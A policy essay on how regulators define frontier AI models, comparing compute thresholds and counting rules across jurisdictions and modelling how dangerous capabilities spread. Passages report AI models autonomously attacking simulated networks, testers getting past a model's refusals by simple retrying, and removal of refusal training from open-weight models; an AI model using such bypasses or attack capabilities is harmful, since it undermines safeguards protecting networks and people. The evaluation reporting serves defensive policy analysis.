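|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier | Not on sale |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | Frontier | No | Frontier |
| Small Korean model | No | Frontier | No | No |

If each country considers only its own models, all four models in the table count as frontier in their own countries. A Korean law of this kind would cover the weakest of them but not the strongest. If Korea also covered imported models but still used the best Korean model for comparison, its threshold would be 111, and many mediocre foreign models would count as frontier.

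Comparing the models on sale in a country works better, but it lets one company's decision about where to sell change another's duties. In the last column, the best model in Europe is DeepSeek's, so the line falls to 135.2 and Mistral's Large 4 becomes a frontier model. Governments can have the same effect by restricting access to models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who aren't US citizens. Under a European rule based on the local market, such an order could give Mistral new duties.

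For unknown risks, a worldwide comparison makes the most sense, because researchers in one country can study a model and publish their findings. For cyberattacks, a comparison with models on the local market matters more, because defenders can only use the models available to them. For a known harm such as help with a pathogen, neither comparison is relevant, and neither is the developer's location.

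The EU's definition refers to "the most advanced models" without limiting them to any country. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it doesn't read this phrase as a fixed level of capability. The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, which includes distributing a model for free in the course of a commercial activity. The EU can therefore compare models worldwide while regulating only those that reach its market, which seems sensible.

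A country that prefers a national comparison could add a fixed minimum, so that a weak model doesn't count as frontier merely because it is the country's best. The World Bank's societal poverty line has a similar floor, but it adds people to the count in very poor countries, while a floor for AI would remove models from the count in countries that have only small developers.

### Where the lines are

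The CSIS report compared nine American and international frameworks. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. They differ much more over which developers have these duties.

| Place | Compute line | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models |
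| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 operations | Nothing more for the basic duties |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP | The most advanced technology, and a risk of wide and serious effects |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | None | Whether the public can use the service |

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Korean law firm, lists three conditions for a "high-performance" AI model: it used at least 10^26 FLOP, it relies on the most advanced technology, and it poses a risk of widespread, significant effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. BSA (2026), a software industry association, says that a model must meet all three. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, mentions only the compute threshold.

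The last two conditions have no numerical threshold. If the meaning of "most advanced" changes as technology improves, the Korean definition is a hybrid of absolute and relative, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could stop qualifying as newer models surpass it. A company could also dispute its status more easily than in California, where status depends only on a number.

It is unclear how many models the Korean threshold covers. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met it, although the government expected some to meet it soon. But Epoch's estimates already put Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. Governments that rely on companies' disclosures can easily reach a lower count than researchers who estimate compute from outside.

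*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that Korean officials described the country's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. Korea may be the first single country to impose such duties, but the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025. Korea is also introducing its rules gradually. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, says the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year.

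China's 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment. The rules can therefore cover a weak chatbot with a large audience, but not a far stronger model that a company uses only internally. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference has a broader definition, but it isn't law.

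Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it worldwide. The EU presumes that it belongs in the top category, where the exemptions for open-source models don't apply. The model is below the compute thresholds in California and South Korea. Under China's Interim Measures, whether the rules cover it depends on who offers it to the public and for what purpose.

A person is normally counted in one country's poverty statistics, but this model is subject to several countries' definitions at once. Its developer may follow the strictest rules everywhere or keep the model out of some markets. A strict rule in one large market can therefore protect people elsewhere, but it can also leave them without the model.

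### One unit, different totals

A FLOP is the same arithmetic step in every country, but the rules for adding up FLOP differ. The European guidelines of July 2025 set a broad general rule and then list exceptions, while California's SB 53 names the training stages that count and leaves most other questions open.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
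| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Developers may leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Developers may leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Developers may leave them out | Not mentioned |
| Integer arithmetic | The line refers to floating-point operations | Counts |

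Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the EU guidelines count the compute for all 100. Suppose a company uses 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^24 on private synthetic data. The EU total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. The stages that SB 53 names, which don't include generating synthetic data, add up to 9 × 10^24. If California adopted a threshold of 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, the same model could be frontier in the EU but not in California.

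The European rules also allow a 30 per cent margin of error in the totals developers report. A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 could honestly report 9.3 × 10^24, because the true total is less than 30 per cent above that. Two companies with identical training runs could thus report totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

South Korea's draft notice of 2026 counts "any training-related computation", including data pre-processing and fine-tuning, but lets companies exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities. BSA objects that the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution" or the "substantial modification" that can give another company the developer's duties.

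The second gap could produce an odd result if one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the modification is substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company takes on all the Korean duties for large-scale AI and the first has none. Those duties include assessing risks from the original training, which the second company can't inspect. In California, the second company wouldn't be a frontier developer, because it used too little compute itself. Under the European guidelines, it wouldn't normally become the provider either, because it added far less than a third of the original compute.

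BSA has an interest in keeping duties narrow, but its point about information is sound. A regulator could require a model's original developer to pass on its risk assessments when another company's changes push the model over the threshold.

Regulators could also agree on how to measure training compute before agreeing on a threshold. Purchasing power parities (PPPs) come from the International Comparison Program, an independent statistical programme under the UN Statistical Commission, and countries use its results while setting very different national poverty lines. A shared method for measuring compute would need worked examples for synthetic data, distillation and later modification, and regular updates as training changes. When the method changed, regulators would have to recalculate the figures for older models, just as the World Bank revises its whole historical series when it adopts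 new PPPs. Otherwise, the number of frontier models could rise only because the method had changed.

Unlike counting rules, purchasing power parities (PPPs) correct for what money buys in each country. A similar correction for AI would lower the compute threshold in countries whose developers get more capability from each FLOP. American export controls may have given Chinese developers a stronger reason to economise on compute. But differences in the price of a haircut can last because haircuts can't be imported, whereas a published training method works anywhere. Lasting differences in efficiency are therefore probably smaller between countries than between developers, so efficiency would be a weak reason for setting separate national FLOP thresholds.

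### A shared number, and who was ahead when governments chose it

The best argument for a fixed threshold in shared rules is that governments can apply it without knowing what developers abroad are doing. To apply a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute, Korean officials would need that run's total, and if the run took place in Texas, they might have no power to demand it. With a fixed threshold, each government can check a developer's own records against the same figure.

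The European Commission gives a related reason for using compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them, so the test should be easy to apply. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and may use other criteria later.

The argument against a fixed line is that it stays where the leading developers were in the year it was chosen. The 10^26 threshold was just beyond the largest American models of 2023, and Korea adopted it partly because the United States had used it. The World Bank's international poverty line is also based on a particular group, but that group is the poorest countries, whose residents the line is meant to identify. The AI threshold is based on where leading developers were, which has no similar link to the point at which models become dangerous.

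Setting an absolute threshold also requires a choice of reference models, and that choice can affect the number. The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models rests on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its draft had proposed a lower number, based partly on models from universities and research non-profits. The Commission then removed these models as unrepresentative and raised the threshold. This was probably reasonable, since the law is mainly about commercial models.

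A fixed threshold can also be harder on latecomers. The early leaders passed 10^25 FLOP before the EU's duties existed, and companies whose general-purpose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. A company that first reaches 10^25 FLOP in 2027 has to comply immediately.

This complaint is fair for unknown risks but much weaker for known harms, since a model that can help with a pathogen is no safer because similar models already exist. If testing costs too much for a late entrant, a government can pay for the tests or share its own testing facilities, which would reduce the burden without exempting the model.

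### Countries behind the frontier

The 10^26 threshold probably places few duties on Korean developers for now. The Ministry of Science and ICT's February 2025 plan to expand the country's computing infrastructure, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, put Korean models more than a year behind American ones and described domestic computing resources as very inadequate for developing high-performance models. By that estimate, Korean models would also have fallen outside a definition that covered only models within a year of the world's best.

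Korea's frontier duties therefore apply mainly to foreign companies, at least at first. Separately, according to the International Trade Administration, the law requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if it averaged at least a million daily Korean users over the last three months of the year. Total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) or AI revenue of 10 billion won also triggers this requirement. The user test gives the government a contact for widely used services, whatever their rank in the world.

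*A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, questions whether a country in this position should base its policy on the frontier. It identifies access to compute as India's main constraint and argues against joining the race to build the largest models. It recommends that public services instead use the smallest model that does the job reliably. For threats that every country faces, it recommends that India adopt defences others have developed and save its own effort for risks particular to India.

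That division of work suggests two definitions for such a country. For pathogens or cyberattacks, it can borrow a capability threshold and test results from abroad, if foreign regulators share them. But a capability threshold won't identify a modest model that makes mistakes in millions of welfare decisions, or a foreign service that a hospital system can't replace. According to the white paper, dependence on foreign models is acceptable in low-risk commercial uses but a structural problem in large public systems. A government could measure that dependence by how many people rely on a model and how quickly a public service could switch to another, regardless of how the model ranks worldwide.

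## What each definition does when capabilities spread

Companies and countries behind the frontier can often build today what only the leaders could build a few years ago. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model in which money buys compute and compute produces performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. The number of operations per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the compute needed to classify images to a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs,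 cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Every such improvement makes an existing ability cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The improvement also increases what a given budget can achieve, so the biggest spenders reach abilities that nobody had before. This is the performance effect.

Their illustration shows how a hypothetical "Capability X" spreads to three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor is far beyond X. A relative definition moves with the large investor, while an absolute definition set at X stays fixed and eventually covers all three developers.

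The leaders' advantage may be larger than this suggests, because they also keep raising their budgets and don't share their best algorithms. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. But if a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and so can anyone who steals unpublished weights.

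Followers also catch up when an ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now improves them very little. Near a ceiling, a relative threshold based on test scores would cover almost every developer, because they all score close to the best. A relative threshold based on compute would still cover only the developers that use the most.

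Large investors aren't always the first to develop a new capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of how far capabilities have spread, because anyone can use them without training a model themselves. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI compares them with the best closed models on its capabilities index. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

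| Measurement | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Measurements differ on whether the gap is narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, whereas AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The tests and models differ, so both may be right. All the measurements put the gap at months rather than years, but they start from the closed model's release, and the company may have had the ability for some time before that.

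New abilities take a little longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers tune small models to particular benchmarks more often than large ones. Even so, a rule that covers only models within a year of the best could stop covering models with a given ability at about the time people can run such models on their own computers.

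Followers may also need far less compute than the leaders did. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 148.2 and used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much.

Algorithms can't have improved 86-fold in half a year. Grok 4 seems to have used unusually large amounts of compute for its score, since GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch labels both estimates speculative. Kimi K2.5 would still fall below California's threshold, the threshold for the European presumption, and a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. But it scored about six points below GPT-5.2 Pro, released the month before, so a rule covering every model within a year of the best would have included it.

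### One dangerous ability, from April to December 2026

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly leading models can improve in a single field. The institute builds simulated company networks, called ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network was small and had weak security, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. A newer version solved it in May, also in 3 of 10 attempts,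 according to The Decoder.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder test with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no weakness planted for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

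The December result overstates what the public could do with these models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Still, the best models went from sometimes taking over a weak network to reliably taking over a hardened one in about eight months.

Open-weight models had not caught up with the April result when AISI tested them in July. On The Last Ones, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI cautions that the past lag can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if the lag held at six to seven months, an open-weight model would match it in about May or June 2027.

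Once several models match the Astra results, a relative definition with a threshold close to the best models will exclude a new model that can do only what Mythos Preview did in April, even though many companies will still have small, weakly defended networks.

### A worked example

The timing is easy to calculate for an invented dangerous ability. Suppose that it first appears in the largest training run so far, which uses 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed to reproduce it then falls threefold a year, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. Both rates are assumptions. With t in years, the compute needed, R, and the largest run, M, are:

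R(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

M(t) = 10^26 × 4^t

R is also the least compute used for any new model with the ability. It starts at exactly 10^26 and falls immediately, so from then on a fixed threshold of 10^26 misses the lowest-compute model with the ability.

Under a relative line at a tenth of the largest run, the cheapest model drops out when R(t) is less than M(t)/10:

10^26 / 3^t < 10^25 × 4^t

10 < 3^t × 4^t = 12^t

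t > ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

With a rising line, the least compute needed to train a model with the capability drops below the line in about 11 months. The two rates multiply because the line rises while the compute needed falls. With a line fixed at 10^25 FLOP, this takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, because the compute needed starts at 10^26 and falls threefold a year. If a regulator lowers the line threefold a year from 10^26, both fall at the same rate and the compute needed never drops below the line.

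The original model stays above the relative line for longer, because its own compute doesn't fall. It falls below the line when 4^t = 10, with t in years, which is after about 20 months. It is then still as dangerous as when its training ended, unless defences have improved.

The table repeats the calculation with other rates. The rates of 1.8 and 5.3 for the fall in compute needed are the ends of the range that Epoch cites for algorithmic progress.

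| Need falls each year | Largest run grows each year | Cheapest model leaves the relative line | Original model leaves the relative line | Cheapest model falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 11 months | 20 months | 2.1 years |
| 1.8-fold | 4-fold | 14 months | 20 months | 3.9 years |
| 5.3-fold | 4-fold | 9 months | 20 months | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 15 months | 40 months | 2.1 years |
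| 3-fold | No growth | 25 months | Never | 2.1 years |

The last row matters because the largest publicly known training run has hardly grown since early 2025. If the largest run stops growing, a relative compute line behaves like a fixed one. The result also depends on the starting point. If the ability first needs 10^26 FLOP when the largest run is already 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4's apparently was, the model that has the ability with the least compute falls below the relative line after only about three months.

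The falling line works only if the regulator lowers it at the right rate. Suppose the regulator lowers it 2.5-fold a year while the compute needed to reach the ability falls threefold. After three years the line is at 6.4 × 10^24, but a developer needs only 3.7 × 10^24. Yearly revisions cause a similar gap, because the compute needed keeps falling between them. To close this gap, the regulator would have to set each year's line at the level it expects to be needed at the end of that year, and accept that the line will cover some harmless models until then.

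### Too few models or too many developers

A relative definition can therefore stop covering a dangerous model while the developer's duties are still useful. When the original model falls outside the definition after 20 months, a newcomer would still need about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to reproduce it. A thief who stole the weights would avoid that entire training run, but under this rule the developer would no longer have to protect the weights.

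California's legislature anticipated part of the problem. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risk. In the example, such models appear within the first year. The law's yearly review of its definition may not help much, because a definition that accurately tracked the frontier could exclude those models.

A capability bar or a falling compute line keeps the ability covered, but the number of developers it covers grows. After five years the falling line in the example is at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Cheaper chips widen access further. If the price of compute halves every two years as well, a run that first cost $300 million would cost about $4 million after three years and $220,000 after five, which a university department or a criminal group could afford.

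At that point a regulator would have to find the developers before it could supervise them. It could no longer rely on asking a handful of companies for their plans. Many of the newcomers might not know that the rule applied to them, and some would be in countries without such a rule.

### Whether a frontier rule should follow old dangers

Supporters of relative definitions can answer that a frontier rule is meant to find new dangers, and that other laws should deal with old ones. A distinction that the policy researcher Helen Toner makes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* supports this. A policy with a "frontier target", such as tracking how fast AI is advancing, can concentrate on the few largest systems. A "fixed-capability target", such as stopping novices from engineering smallpox, is much harder to meet because it keeps getting cheaper to build a model with that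 capability.

This is a good reason to use a relative line for unknown risks, but it is less convincing as a defence of laws whose stated purpose is to prevent particular catastrophes. Toner counts help with biological weapons and with hacking critical infrastructure as fixed-capability targets, and California's law lists both among its harms. If a relative rule stops covering these harms after a year or two, another rule has to cover them, and in most places none exists.

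### Adaptation buffers

A stronger reply is that society can prepare while an ability spreads. Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. They could lengthen it by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

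If the preparations succeed, lifting the duties that apply to an old model does little harm, but the buffer may be short. Toner wrote that an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch later estimated 6 to 12 months, and for cyber abilities, an open-weight model may catch up within half a year.

Attackers can also use defenders' security fixes to build attacks. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. In such cases, defenders have until the next update to respond, rather than until the next generation of models.

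Open models help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the OpenAI breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers Delangue's claim overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

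Having a better model than attackers helps defenders much less in biology than in computer security. A company with a better model can find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once. The argument also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control.

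None of this justifies ending the duties attached to a model after a fixed interval. The buffer argument supports ending them once defences have improved, whereas a relative line ends them once other models have improved. Defences may have improved by then too, but a regulator that uses only the relative line will not know whether they have.

### When anyone can have it

The third reply is that the danger remains, but rules for developers may no longer reduce it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with harmful ones. The paper recommends more work on reducing the harm from abilities that have already spread.

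To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that real controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly even though enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck.

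Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. A long attack run cost them an estimated $1.19 with this model, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker who meets strong safeguards on one company's service therefore has a cheap alternative if an open model is good enough for the job.

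But duties lose their value at different times:

| How far the ability has spread | What duties on developers can still do |
|---|---|
| Only the leaders have it | Prevent theft and misuse, and give governments early warning |
| Others can train it, but no open-weight model has it | Do the same, if the rule reaches the new developers |
| A good open-weight model has it | Limit misuse of hosted services and report incidents, though protecting similar weights from theft achieves little |
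| Almost anyone can train it or run it | Very little, so the effort has to move to defences and to other inputs, such as synthetic DNA |

A relative threshold does not account for these stages. In the worked example, it stops covering the cheapest model after 11 months, when only developers who can afford about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute can have such a model, unless somebody has published the weights. The reply is right about the bottom row of the table, but it does not justify ending duties in the second row.

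### A danger list and a moving group

The distinction between the two targets suggests a two-part legal definition, though Toner doesn't propose one. Duties would apply to any model that passed a test on a fixed list of dangerous abilities, whatever its size or rank. They would also apply to any model in a moving group of the newest and most capable, such as those that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. This rule would cover a model that meets either condition, whereas most hybrid poverty lines take the higher of two cut-offs.

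The parts would carry different duties. Developers of models in the moving group would test broadly for new abilities, which are most likely to appear in those models. When the tests found a dangerous ability, the regulator would add it to the list, and it would stay there after the first model with it had left the moving group. Models covered only by the list would need safeguards against the particular harm, but their developers would not have to search for new abilities, because a search would be expensive and would probably find little.

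OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity shows what an entry might look like. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Because the targets must be hardened, the capability needed to reach the threshold rises as defenders improve their systems, not as rival models improve.

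Such an entry also seems testable. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, never solved Zero Energy, while AISI thought its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. This is encouraging, although the sample is only three models from one company and the network was simulated.

Finding every model that belongs on the list would be harder. The regulator could begin with the strongest open-weight models, as AISI did when it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the best of them fail a test, weaker general-purpose models probably would too, so the regulator wouldn't need to examine hundreds. It would need a separate search for specialised models like AlphaFold, which can be dangerous in one field even with very little compute. Governments would also have to include open models, which the White House's voluntary reviews apparently don't cover so far, according to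 The Next Web.

The list might discourage some companies from publishing weights, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies it no longer controls. Delaying release may be worthwhile when no open model yet has the ability in question. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, initially limited access to selected security partners. A staged release like this gives defenders some time to prepare, which an immediate public download would not. The case for delay is much weaker once an equally capable model is available.

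The list's main weakness is that it can only grow unless somebody removes entries. If nearly every new model eventually passes a test, small developers will have duties that no longer protect anyone. Officials may be reluctant to declare an old danger over, and companies will press them to do it too soon. The law could require a yearly review of each entry and allow a duty to end only if defences have made the ability much less harmful, or if the duty no longer reduces the harm because people can easily get the ability elsewhere. In the second case the danger remains, so before the duty ends, the regulator should have to name the agency that will deal with it.
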